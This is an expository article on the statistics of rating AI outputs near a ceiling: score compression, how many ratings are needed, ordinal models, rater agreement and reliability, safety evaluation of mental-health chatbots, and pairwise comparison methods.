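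| Distance above the top cut-off | Chance of the top score | Information in one rating | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.250 | 16 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | about 230 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | about 1,620 |

The lower scores are little help in telling apart outputs far above the top cut-off. These outputs are even further above the other cut-offs, so raters almost never give them a 3 or a 2. The technical note *Dichotomous & Polytomous Category Information* likewise finds that the information from every score tends to zero at the extremes of the latent scale.

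Some rater error helps to distinguish between outputs well above the cut-off. For an output four units above it, a less consistent rater, with *a* = 0.5, provides more information than a rater with *a* = 1 (0.026 compared with 0.018). This is because the less consistent rater sometimes gives a lower score by mistake, and does so more often for weaker outputs. At the cut-off itself, the less consistent rater provides only a quarter as much information as the rater with *a* = 1.

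When every rater gives an output the top score, the model fits those scores better the higher the estimate of quality, so the best-fitting estimate is infinite. Samejima notes that some patterns of answers put the estimate at the end of the range, and discusses adding what is already known about the distribution of quality. Choi and colleagues do this by assuming in advance that quality follows a standard normal distribution. This keeps their estimates finite, but the estimate for an output with only top scores depends heavily on that assumption.

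### How many ratings it takes to separate two systems

Compression also raises the number of ratings needed to compare systems. Suppose two systems differ by 0.3 standard deviations on the latent scale, and a developer compares only their ceiling rates, p₁ for the weaker system and p₂ for the stronger. The developer wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of ratings needed per system is roughly

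n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If the top cut-off is at the weaker system's mean, half of that system's ratings are top scores, compared with Φ(0.3), or 62%, of the stronger system's. The formula then gives 7.85 × (0.250 + 0.236) / 0.118², or about 270 ratings per system.

If the cut-off is two standard deviations lower, as if both systems had improved by the same amount, the ceiling rates become 97.7% and 98.9%, and the developer needs about 1,780 ratings per system. The systems still differ in quality as much as before, but the gap between their ceiling rates has shrunk from 12 percentage points to 1.2.

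| Top cut-off relative to the weaker system's mean | Weaker system's ceiling rate | Stronger system's ceiling rate | Ratings needed per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the mean | 50.0% | 61.8% | about 270 |
| 1 standard deviation below | 84.1% | 90.3% | about 450 |
| 2 standard deviations below | 97.7% | 98.9% | about 1,780 |
| 3 standard deviations below | 99.87% | 99.95% | about 19,000 |

If raters could report their impressions on an unlimited scale, about 170 ratings per system would be enough. A ceiling rate of 50% therefore means the developer needs relatively few extra ratings, even though it far exceeds the 15% convention. The developer needs far more when nearly every rating is a top score, which is common for safety, where low scores are rare failures.

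Systems A and B resemble the second row. At their observed ceiling rates of 84% and 90%, a developer would need about 490 ratings of each to tell them apart. Comparing their average ratings instead, which also uses the difference between fours and threes, reduces this only to about 470.

These figures assume that impressions are normally distributed with the same spread for both systems, that every rater uses the same cut-off, and that the ratings are independent. Ratings by the same person or of answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so a study usually needs more ratings. Giving both systems the same prompts can reduce the number needed, because the developer can compare the answers prompt by prompt and so account for differences in prompt difficulty.

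The same calculation helps to interpret the almost identical safety scores of GPT-5's and the experts' lists in the therapy study. The specialists gave 216 safety ratings to GPT-5's lists and 54 to the experts'. Even if all these ratings had been independent and the experts' lists had earned 90% fives, the study would have had 80% power to detect a difference only if GPT-5's share of fives was about 76% or lower, a gap of more than half a standard deviation in the threshold model. The similar scores therefore rule out a very large difference in safety but are compatible with a moderate one.

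### When averages miss, invent or reverse a difference

Most researchers compare ratings by averaging them, which treats the scores as metric data, where a step from 4 to 5 is worth as much as a step from 3 to 4. The scores are ordinal, which means we know their order but not the distances between them. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed every article in three psychology journals that mentioned "Likert", a common type of rating scale. All of the articles that analysed ordinal data treated it as metric.

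Liddell and Kruschke show that treating ordinal ratings as metric data can lead researchers to miss a real difference, find one that does not exist, or get the direction of a difference wrong. In a figure in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, they show that all three errors arise because an average score depends on both the mean and the spread of latent quality. Four invented systems illustrate this near a ceiling. The cut-offs between the five scores are at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 on the latent scale.

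| System | Latent mean | Latent standard deviation | Ceiling rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5.0 | 0.5 | 84% | 4.84 |
| D | 5.0 | 2.0 | 60% | 4.23 |
| E | 5.5 | 2.0 | 69% | 4.44 |
| F | 7.0 | 2.0 | 89% | 4.84 |

C and D have the same latent mean, but their average scores differ by 0.61. C and F have the same average score, but F's latent mean is 2 points higher. E has a higher latent mean than C but a lower average score. Because the scale stops at 5, the less consistent system in each comparison gets no extra credit for exceptional outputs to offset the points it loses for weak ones. Collecting more ratings would not fix these errors and would make a researcher more confident in the wrong conclusion.

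All three errors depend on the systems having different spreads. If the spreads and cut-offs are the same, a system with a higher latent mean always has a higher expected average score, although a ceiling can shrink the gap. Comparing averages is therefore riskiest when one system's quality is steady and the other's varies widely.

An ordinal model estimates the cut-offs from the data instead of assuming that they are equally spaced. In the version that Liddell and Kruschke recommend, called ordered probit, the chance of score *i* is

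P(Y = i) = Φ((τᵢ − μ) / σ) − Φ((τᵢ₋₁ − μ) / σ)

where μ is the system's latent mean and σ its latent standard deviation. The software finds the cut-offs, means and spreads that best explain how often each score occurs. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial on fitting such models in the statistical software R. As Schnuerch and colleagues explain, the usual version lets the systems differ only in their means. It would put C ahead of E, just as the averages do, so a researcher who suspects unequal spreads has to estimate them separately.

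Ordinal models can also detect small differences with less data. In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) fitted ordinal models to six datasets of human ratings of machine-written text, most of them on six-point scales. They used the results to simulate experiments comparing two systems, with 100 simulations per condition. The ordinal model was always more likely to detect a true difference than a standard model that treats scores as numbers. With 50 items per system, it had about as much power as the standard model had with 100.

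The advantage was greatest when differences were small and raters varied a lot. Howcroft and Rieser consider those conditions typical of this research, and conclude that most human evaluations of generated text are too small to detect the usual differences between systems. However, they simulated the ratings with an ordinal model, which favours ordinal analysis, so the advantage may be smaller in real data.

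A more basic limit near a ceiling is that every output above the top cut-off gets a 5, however good it is. In the example above, C gets a larger share of fives than E, and a larger share of scores at or above every lower point on the scale. E's higher latent mean comes entirely from outputs above the top cut-off. An analyst using an ordinal model would infer that those outputs exist from E's low scores, because the model assumes a normal curve, whose tails are equally long. The ratings can't test that inference. If E's outputs were sometimes poor but never exceptional, the model would rank the wrong system higher.

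Schnuerch and colleagues suggest comparing whole distributions before comparing averages. One system stochastically dominates another if its share of ratings at or above each score is never smaller, and is larger for at least one score. The dominant system then scores higher on any reasonable summary. When neither system dominates, which one scores higher depends on the summary. Their example is an invented survey in which college students report feeling sad more often than Marines on average, but 30% of the Marines and only 20% of the students say they are always sad.

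System B dominates A in its 50 ratings, since it has more fives and more ratings of at least four. Neither C nor F dominates the other. F gets more fives (89% compared with 84%), but about 4% of its ratings are threes or lower, compared with 0.1% of C's. Both average 4.84, but a developer should choose between them deliberately, because a user may care more about avoiding bad answers than about getting a few more excellent ones.

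### Agreement between raters

Researchers often report how closely raters agree, but agreement is hard to interpret when most scores are the same. Suppose two raters sort the same 100 outputs into top scores and lower scores, and agree on 90 of them. Of the other ten, each rater gives a top score to five that the other marks down. The two most common agreement coefficients give very different results depending on how the 90 agreements are split between top and lower scores.

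| | Agreements all at the top | Agreements evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the top score | 90 | 45 |
| Both give a lower score | 0 | 45 |
| Only one gives the top score | 10 | 10 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Both coefficients subtract the agreement expected by chance (pₑ) from the observed agreement (pₒ). Each equals (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), but they estimate pₑ differently.

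**Cohen's kappa** calculates chance agreement by assuming that each rater keeps their own share of top scores but hands them out at random. When the agreements are all at the top, each rater gives 95 top scores out of 100, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. The raters agreed on 0.90 of the outputs, so kappa is −0.005 / 0.095, or about −0.05. When the agreements are evenly split, each rater gives 50 top scores, chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. Kappa therefore measures whether the raters pick out the same outputs more often than they would by luck.

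**Gwet's AC1** assumes that raters guess only some of the time, and less often when nearly all the scores are the same. With two categories, its chance agreement is 2q(1 − q), where *q* is the average share of top scores. For the agreements at the top, that is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and AC1 is 0.805 / 0.905, or about 0.89. AC1 measures how consistently two raters give the same score, after a small deduction for guessing, so it is useful for judging whether a second rater would probably have given the same score as the first.

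A high AC1 does not show that raters can tell outputs apart. Two people who never read the outputs and each gave top scores to a random 95% of them would agree, on average, 90.5% of the time. Their kappa would be 0, but their AC1 would be about 0.895, slightly higher than that of the raters in the example.

A kappa near zero does not show that the raters are careless either, because all 100 outputs may be equally good. Kappa is also unstable when low scores are rare. If both raters had marked down three of the 90 outputs to which they both gave the top score, kappa would have risen from −0.05 to 0.32. A study with a severe ceiling should therefore report the counts themselves. When all the agreements were on the top score, at least one rater marked down 10 outputs and both marked down none. When the agreements were split evenly between top and lower scores, those counts were 55 and 45.

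Strong agreement between raters, even when corrected for chance, doesn't prove that a scale works. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate nearly 6,000 social media comments for different aspects of hate speech, mostly on five-point scales. The models agreed well on whether a comment called for violence (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.758), but the cut-offs between the five responses were out of order. On a working scale, each higher response should require a more hateful comment than the last. This disorder often means that raters rarely use the middle responses, so a five-point scale may separate only two or three levels. The raters in this study were language models, but people can also agree on the extremes and barely use the points between them.

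### Agreement in the OpenAI summary ratings

In the OpenAI summary data, it is hard to tell whether low agreement reflects skewed scores or real disagreement. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measured agreement on the 371 summaries with more than one rater. They used quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. Kappa was 0.50 for accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence. They attribute the low values to the heavily skewed scores.

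Skew alone can lower kappa. Suppose two raters' underlying impressions correlate at 0.8, and each gives the top score when their impression exceeds a shared cut-off. In the threshold model, kappa for a simple split between top and lower scores is 0.59 if the cut-off is at the mean and 0.42 if it is two standard deviations lower, even though the raters are equally perceptive in both cases. A drop of this kind is also plausible for weighted kappa on a seven-point scale, though weighted kappa will not behave in exactly the same way.

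However, skew is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Scores of 7 were most common for accuracy and coherence, yet accuracy had the highest kappa and coherence the lowest. The raters also disagreed substantially on some summaries. Their accuracy scores matched in 68.5% of pairs, differed by one point in only about 9%, and differed by two or more points in 22.6%.

The rubric caps the accuracy score at 5 for any unsupported statement, which may explain why so few accuracy scores were just one point apart. A rater who notices a small error is likely to give a 5, while one who misses it is likely to give a 7. If so, much of the disagreement was about whether a summary contained an error at all, which matters more than how generously two people use the scale. Adjusting for each rater's severity would only partly correct this disagreement, because noticing a particular error is not a general tendency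 like severity.

### Reliability when the spread shrinks

Reliability falls when outputs become more alike, even if raters are as careful as before. The variance of the ratings is the sum of the variance due to error and the variance due to real differences between outputs. *Item Response Theory* gives the standard deviation of the error as s√(1 − r), where *s* is the observed standard deviation and *r* is the reliability.

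Suppose a system's ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of 0.8. The total variance is 1, of which 0.8 reflects real differences and 0.2 is error. The system then improves, its worst outputs disappear, and the standard deviation halves to 0.5, so the total variance falls to 0.5² = 0.25. If the error variance is still 0.2, only 0.05 reflects real differences, and reliability is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. Most of the remaining variation is rater error, even though the raters judge as well as before. The same loss of spread can weaken a rating's correlation with later outcomes.

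How much reliability drops depends on how much the standard deviation falls. In the Hyperscribe study, the standard deviation fell by only about a sixth between the first and fifth versions, because a few scores were very low. If reliability had started at 0.8 and the error had stayed constant, reliability would have dropped only to 0.72. A few bad outputs can therefore keep reliability high even when the ratings can't distinguish between the good ones.

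The calculation also assumes constant error, which is a simplification when a ceiling shrinks the spread. Outputs far above the top cut-off get a 5 from almost everyone, so the error in their scores shrinks along with the real differences. Reliability may then fall by less than the calculation suggests, as kappa did in the threshold example, falling from 0.59 to 0.42. Researchers therefore need to re-estimate reliability whenever a system improves.

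More ratings per output can restore reliability. If one rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent ratings has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If reliability has fallen to 0.2, it takes 16 raters per output to bring it back to 0.8. That may be worthwhile when choosing between particular outputs, such as two versions of a leaflet for patients. To compare systems, a developer usually gains more by spreading the 16 ratings over 16 different outputs, except for the outputs that raters must share to adjust for rater severity, because this averages out the differences between outputs as well as the raters' errors.

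## Safety ratings when almost every output passes

Most answers from a modern chatbot are harmless, so even a strict panel will give most of them the top score for safety. A developer needs to know how often the chatbot does something dangerous, and the average score is a poor measure of that. On a scale of 1 to 7, a chatbot that earns 93 sevens and 7 sixes averages 6.93. One that earns 99 sevens and a single 1 averages slightly higher, at 6.94, even though only the second chatbot gave a dangerous answer.

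Rare failures matter because so many people use chatbots. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of roughly 1.2 million weekly users who indicate a suicide plan or intent to ChatGPT. If each had one such conversation a week and the chatbot mishandled one in 1,000, it would fail about 1,200 people every week.

### A therapy chatbot with 44 perfect scores out of 48

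Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Artificial Users and Psychotherapist Assessment*, tested a chatbot for young people with depression. It ran on GPT-4o and led users through a first session of behavioural activation, a treatment that helps patients plan enjoyable or meaningful activities. Psychotherapists read 48 dialogues and rated the safety of each on a single seven-point item. They gave 44 dialogues a 7, three a 6 and one a 5, for an average of 6.90. A chatbot that received a 1 in about one of every 58 dialogues and a 7 in the rest would have the same average.

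Two of the ten raters were licensed psychotherapists and eight were still in clinical training. Each read three to six dialogues, so few dialogues could have had a second rater. General leniency does not explain the safety scores well, because the same raters gave averages of only 4.94 for overall treatment quality and 3.92 for how well the chatbot explained rewards.

The raters' comments mention problems that the safety scores barely reflect. The chatbot recommended an evening nap to a user who, one therapist thought, would probably stay in bed. It accepted food as a reward, and in one dialogue it did not ask how severe a user's low mood was. Whether these count as safety failures depends on how broadly we define harm, and an item about avoiding harmful content leaves the definition to the rater.

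No patients took part. GPT-4o also played the users, based on five case descriptions that the researchers varied by severity of depression, openness and other traits. This protected ill people from an untested chatbot, but the therapists rated the simulated users' authenticity at only 3.75 out of 7 and found them far too compliant. Kuhlmeier and colleagues left simulated crises to future work, so the chatbot's safety scores come from conversations that gave it few chances to fail badly. They also rewrote some of its instructions after the ratings, so the scores apply to an earlier version.

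### What a clean record rules out

Suppose we count any score below 5 as a failure, which gives no failures in 48 dialogues. If the true failure rate is *p* and the dialogues are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)⁴⁸. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)⁴⁸ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/48) = 0.060

The clean record is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, or one dialogue in 17. Dividing 3 by the number of dialogues gives a quick approximation, which is 6.25% here.

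The calculation assumes that graders notice every failure. If they catch a share *s* of them, the chance that they report none is (1 − sp)⁴⁸, and the bound rises to 0.060 / s. If they catch half, the bound is about 12%.

| Dialogues with no reported failure | Upper bound if graders catch every failure | Upper bound if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 6.0% | 12.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.20% |

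Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 dialogues with no failures found, or 6,000 if graders miss half of the failures. The therapists in the study spent one to two hours each, including an interview. At that pace, 3,000 dialogues would take the same ten people roughly 60 to 125 hours each.

Developers can estimate how much their graders miss by adding outputs with planted faults and counting how many the graders catch. The estimate will be too low if the planted faults are easier to spot than the real ones.

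The 6% bound is also too low for this study. The 48 users came from five case descriptions, so their dialogues probably resembled one another. If they carried only as much information as 24 independent dialogues, the bound would be about 12% even with perfect graders. If the 48 dialogues were independent but we counted the single score of 5 as a failure, the bound would be 9.5%. No such adjustment can make up for unrepresentative users. The simulated users were compliant, so the bound does not cover how often the chatbot would fail with a hostile or suicidal person.

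Comparing two systems is just as hard. A system that fails once in 100 outputs has a 60.5% chance of no failures in 50 outputs (0.99⁵⁰), and one that fails once in 1,000 has a 95.1% chance (0.999⁵⁰). Neither will fail in its 50 outputs about 58% of the time, although one has ten times the failure rate of the other. A developer would need roughly 1,060 ratings of each system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to the formula for comparing two ceiling rates.

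False alarms become a problem when failures are rare. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 outputs, and graders catch half the failures but wrongly flag 1% of safe outputs. In 10,000 outputs, they would flag 5 of the 10 failures and about 100 safe outputs. The flagged share would be about ten times the true failure rate, and fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct. A second reviewer should therefore check each flagged output before anyone reports a failure rate.

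### How far experts agree

These calculations treat each output as either a pass or a failure, but experts often disagree about which it is. Three recent projects measured that disagreement in mental-health conversations with simulated users.

Doctors' agreement on safety ratings was low in SIM-VAIL, an automated chatbot audit described in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026). One language model played users with vulnerabilities such as psychosis or depression, nine chatbots answered, and another model scored the answers. To check those scores, 27 doctors rated single exchanges from 1 (safe and appropriate) to 10 (clearly harmful). At least two doctors rated each of 104 exchanges, and their ratings correlated at 0.41. The intraclass correlation, an estimate of the reliability of one doctor's rating, was 0.31. At that level,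 reaching a reliability of 0.8 would require averaging ratings from about nine doctors per exchange.

A ceiling cannot explain these low figures. Weilnhammer and colleagues chose exchanges from all ten levels of the automated score, so the doctors saw many bad answers as well as good ones. Reliability would probably be lower in ordinary conversations, where nearly all answers are safe. The low correlation is also not mainly due to some doctors rating more harshly than others, because the researchers subtracted each doctor's average rating before calculating it. The doctors may have disagreed partly because they saw each exchange without the rest of the conversation. Of the ten who reported a specialty or general role, none worked in psychiatry.

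Clinicians agreed much more in the human validation of VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians rate each of 90 conversations on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts and whether it directed the user to human care. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, was 0.77. All three chose the same category in 336 of 450 judgements.

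When the clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between opposite ends of the scale, "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", which made up 27.5% of the 229 conflicting pairs of ratings. The rubric makes such splits likely because a single serious fault is enough for the worst rating. If two clinicians disagree only about whether one question about safety was clear enough, one can give the best rating and the other the worst.

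*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots in conversations with simulated teenagers. Three clinicians judged each of 30 conversations against 22 criteria, and alpha among them was 0.55. For 658 combinations of conversation and criterion, they could answer that the criterion did not apply, or that the chatbot had met, partly met or missed it. At least two of the three agreed on 612 combinations, and all three gave different answers on the other 46. In VERA-MH, all three clinicians differed on only one of 450 judgements.

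| Project | Raters | Preparation | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIM-VAIL | 27 doctors | Written instructions with examples | 1 to 10 | Intraclass correlation 0.31 |
| VERA-MH | 6 clinicians at one company | Training, calibration and feedback between batches | 4 categories for each of 5 aspects | Alpha 0.77 |
| SAFE-Teen | 10 clinicians from varied settings | Two calibration rounds | 4 categories for each of 22 criteria | Alpha 0.55 |

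The figures are not directly comparable, because the tasks and statistics differ. In SAFE-Teen, for example, most answers were that a criterion did not apply, and such a lopsided split can lower alpha, as it does kappa. Even so, the group with the most shared preparation had the closest agreement. All six VERA-MH clinicians worked for Spring Health, which developed the test, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared culture and risk guidelines may have raised the clinicians' agreement.

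### Agreement on the rules and protection from harm

Shared criteria raise agreement because raters know what to look for. Suppose a rubric requires every answer to a distressed user to include a crisis line's phone number. Raters would agree almost perfectly, since anyone can see whether the number is there. Their agreement would not show that users call the number, or that those who call are safer afterwards. Raters would agree just as well if the rubric rewarded a habit that drives people away, such as repeating the number in every message.

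VERA-MH's criteria have better support than this invented rule because they draw on research, clinical guidelines and outside feedback. But the validation study tested whether people and language models apply the criteria consistently. Bentley and colleagues say they do not yet know whether the results carry over to real conversations and user outcomes. This is difficult to find out, partly because serious harms are rare and hard to observe.

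### Disagreement that is not error

More training helps when a rater has overlooked something or misunderstood a rule, but it may not help when raters have read the same answer carefully and want different things from a chatbot. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses on mental health. The psychiatrists agreed little despite their similar training, with intraclass correlations between 0.087 and 0.295. Jafari and colleagues attribute this to "principled disagreement" about what makes a response appropriate, and argue that better calibration would not resolve it.

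That conclusion is plausible but stronger than the study's design supports. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study cannot measure how consistent each psychiatrist's ratings are. If many scores changed on a second reading, some of the disagreement between psychiatrists would be ordinary inconsistency. Stable scores would be better evidence of a lasting difference in outlook.

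The SAFE-Teen clinicians had differences of this kind during calibration, when they found it hard to agree on how far a chatbot should probe for risk if probing might introduce worries the teenager did not have. Clinicians may also disagree when a teenager refuses to involve anyone else. One may want the chatbot to keep encouraging outside help, while another may fear that pressure will end the conversation. Mock and colleagues' criteria often require the chatbot to keep trying. That determines the score, but it doesn't show which approach is better for the teenager.

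Sometimes more than one score is defensible because the wording is ambiguous, which is known as **rating indeterminacy**. If a user writes "I can't do this anymore", a rater who reads it as a sign of suicide risk will fail a chatbot that does not ask about suicide, while a rater who reads it as a complaint about work may find nothing wrong with the same reply. If raters must choose one score, the data will not show whether they thought another was also reasonable. Researchers can ask raters to mark every score they would accept, or to record how they understood the user.

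The usual remedy of adding raters and taking the majority view can hide a disagreement about values. Suppose a third of all qualified clinicians would call a certain answer harmful. A majority would call it harmful in 26% of random panels of three, but in only 14% of random panels of nine. The larger panel gives a more stable verdict, but a third of clinicians still see harm. Reporting the share of raters who see harm preserves that information and lets a developer decide how large a minority should block a release.

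Doctors, therapists and other clinicians did all the human rating in these studies. Patients, teenagers or parents might judge the same answers differently. So might clinicians from other countries, as Jafari and colleagues note about their US-trained psychiatrists. If groups differ, a single average would depend on how many people from each group the researchers recruited. Separate results for each group would show the difference, if each group had enough raters.

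### Sampling risky cases

Developers can restore the spread in safety scores by choosing conversations where failure is likely and asking raters about specific failures. Most of the VERA-MH conversations involved users with some suicide risk, and clinicians rated 23.9% of the chatbots' behaviour as having high potential for harm and 30.7% as best practice.

SAFE-Teen separated 18 chatbots just as clearly, with failure rates from 14.0% to 62.4%. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and a language model scored the conversations against the 22 criteria. Scoring by named criteria also shows what went wrong. An added instruction that identified the user as a teenager and included safety guidance cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. A single safety score could have hidden the lack of improvement on suicide risk.

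Scores on a hard test can also reach a ceiling. In SIM-VAIL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 for concerning behaviour, where 1 is the best possible score. When Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated the audit with a different model playing the users and scoring the answers, the average rose to 1.9. A near-perfect score may therefore mean that a particular tester cannot expose any more of a system's faults.

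The failure rate in a risky sample does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. The simulated users in SIM-VAIL had instructions to draw out unsafe answers, and the same chatbots behaved better with simulated users who had no mental-health vulnerability. Such a test can easily produce a higher failure rate than everyday conversations do, so the results may not be the "risk floor" that Weilnhammer and colleagues describe.

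The counting rule can raise the failure rate further. SAFE-Teen continues each scenario in several versions, in which the teenager accepts help, refuses it or pushes back. A chatbot fails a criterion for the whole scenario if it fails in any version. With nine independent versions and a 5% chance of failure in each, it would fail the criterion in 37% of scenarios (1 − 0.95⁹). This rule suits a developer who wants to find weaknesses, but the resulting rate is not the chance that one teenager's conversation goes wrong.

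Risky samples can also reverse the order of two systems. Suppose that 1% of ordinary conversations are risky. System G fails in 10% of the risky conversations and 0.5% of the others, while System H fails in 20% and 0.1%. A test made up only of risky conversations would favour G. To get the rate in ordinary use, we weight each failure rate by how common that kind of conversation is:

G: 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.5% = 0.60%

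H: 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.30%

H fails half as often overall, though a developer might still prefer G if failures in risky conversations do much more damage.

The weighting works only if the developer knows how common each kind of conversation is and has tested a representative sample of each. A company with access to real conversations could sort them by apparent risk, sample the risky ones more heavily, and then weight each group's results by its share of all conversations. Invented scenarios have no known share of ordinary use, so the developer cannot use this method to convert their failure rates into a rate for ordinary use.

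## Ways to recover differences between good outputs

When most outputs get the top score, researchers can ask raters to compare outputs instead of scoring them one at a time, use a finer scale, mark each error, or work through a checklist. Researchers can also keep the rating method and choose harder prompts. All of these collect new information. Adjusting the existing scores, as the Rasch model does for rater severity, can't separate two outputs that every rater gave a 5.

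### Why comparisons have no ceiling

A rater who gives two outputs a 5 may still think that one is better. In the threshold model, an absolute rating records only which cut-offs the rater's impression of an output exceeds. In a pairwise comparison, the rater picks the output that made the better impression, so the chance that B's output beats A's is

P(B beats A) = Φ((θ_B − θ_A) / (σ√2))

The √2 is there because both impressions contain error. The top cut-off does not appear in the formula, so two outputs far above it are as easy to tell apart as two mediocre ones.

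Pairwise comparisons save the most work when nearly all ratings are top scores. If two systems differ by 0.3 standard deviations on the latent scale, a random output from the stronger system beats a random output from the weaker one about 58% of the time. A developer needs about 275 comparisons, or 550 outputs read, for an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Comparing how often each system gets the top score instead takes about 540 readings when half of the weaker system's ratings are top scores, but about 3,560 when 97.7% are.

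This calculation assumes that raters can tell excellent outputs apart as well as they can mediocre ones. If two outputs seem identical to a rater, comparing them gives no more information than rating both a five.

### From wins to a ranking

For two systems, a count of wins is enough. To rank many systems, researchers usually fit the **Bradley-Terry model**, which gives each system *i* a positive strength γᵢ:

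P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Take systems A and B, which averaged 4.80 and 4.88 out of 5. Suppose raters compare 200 pairs of their answers and prefer B's in 120. B's win rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 53% to 67%, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance. In the model, B is 1.5 times as strong as A, because 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 0.6. If a third system beats B 60% of the time, its strength is 2.25 times A's, and its predicted win rate against A is 69%. Raters therefore don't have to compare every system with every other one. But the prediction can fail if raters value different things in different pairs.

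The strengths are relative. Doubling all of them leaves every predicted win rate unchanged, and B would still be predicted to win 60% of comparisons whether both systems were excellent or both were dangerous. *POLYRATING* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) describes a related problem with leaderboards that rank systems separately for coding, mathematics and other tasks. Adding the same number to every rating for one task doesn't change how well the ratings fit the data, so a system's higher rating for coding doesn't show that it is better at coding than at mathematics. To decide whether B is good enough to release, a developer still needs an absolute standard, such as a minimum score or a list of unacceptable faults.

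### Forced choices between equals

Many comparisons require raters to pick a winner even when they have no preference. If B's 60% comes from such a comparison, raters might slightly prefer B in most of the 200 pairs. Or they might have no preference in 160 pairs, where their guesses split evenly, and prefer B in the other 40. The totals would be 120 to 80 in both cases.

Letting raters record a tie distinguishes these cases and removes the noise that guessing adds. If B has 40 wins, 160 ties and no losses, and each tie counts as half a win, B still scores 60%, but the 95% interval narrows to about 57% to 63%. Dekoninck and colleagues count ties this way, following Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from two models. The number of ties is worth reporting separately, because a user who can't tell the two systems' answers apart in four pairs out of five has little reason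 to switch.

### Preferences for length and style

A pairwise comparison has no ceiling, but raters can still prefer an output for the wrong reason. Dekoninck and colleagues estimated how features of an answer, such as length and readability, affected people's choices on Chatbot Arena by adding terms for them to each system's base rating. The typical difference in length between two competing answers added about 41 rating points to the longer one. At the time, only 50 points separated the first and tenth systems on the leaderboard. Readability added about 11 points and position on the screen about 3.

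With length in the model, a developer can estimate how systems would rank if their answers were equally long. This can overcorrect, because some long answers win by including a useful warning or an extra step, and removing the effect of length removes part of the credit for that content. A developer can't tell from the ratings alone how much of the 41 points raters gave for length itself.

### Ranking within categories

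Ranking extends comparison to more than two outputs. *From "Help" to Helpful* (Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2026) used it to evaluate subject lines for emails to a German counselling service. People often write to such services with subjects like "Help", which makes it hard for counsellors to see which messages are urgent. Eleven language models each wrote a subject line of up to six words for 23 invented email threads. Five counselling professionals and four AI systems judged all 253 lines.

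Ranking eleven subject lines at once overwhelmed the assessors, so they sorted the lines into Good, Fair and Poor and then ranked them within each group. The groups provide an absolute standard that a ranking lacks, because even the best of eleven bad lines can be placed in Poor.

GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo each had 73% of their lines rated Good, but their average ranks were 3.21 and 3.46, where 1 is best. Two versions of SauerkrautLM, a family of models adapted for German, each had 54% rated Good, but their average ranks were 4.26 and 5.19. The categories had already distinguished this second pair, since 12% of one model's ratings were Poor and 22% of the other's.

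Steigerwald and Albrecht conclude that the categories alone are enough for most decisions about which model to use. Across the eleven models, the share of Good ratings correlated with the average rank at −0.97. They had expected a strong correlation because assessors ranked lines only within the categories they had already chosen.

Their data may understate what ranking can add. To raise agreement, they kept only the 137 lines for which at least six of the nine assessors chose the same category. This removed the lines that were hardest to categorise, including more than half of the Fair ratings.

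It also left only 15 lines by GPT-4o and 11 by GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the average ranks of individual lines had a standard deviation of just one place, the standard error of the difference between the two models would be 0.4 places, larger than the observed gap of 0.25. So the ranking broke the tie but did not establish which model was better. All four AI assessors and both leading models were from OpenAI, so the assessors may have favoured a familiar style.

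### What comparisons cost

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues at the Fraunhofer research institute in Germany found that comparisons can be expensive. They tested four rating methods, along with interviews and written comments. Four language models each supplied one good and one bad answer to a workplace question. Twenty people judged the eight answers, five with each rating method. The researchers then estimated how many raters a full study would need and what it would cost at €12 an hour.

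| Method | Average minutes per rater | Raters needed to compare the eight texts | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute rating on a five-point scale | 26 | 13 | €69 |
| Yes or no for each criterion | 33 | 160 | €1,044 |
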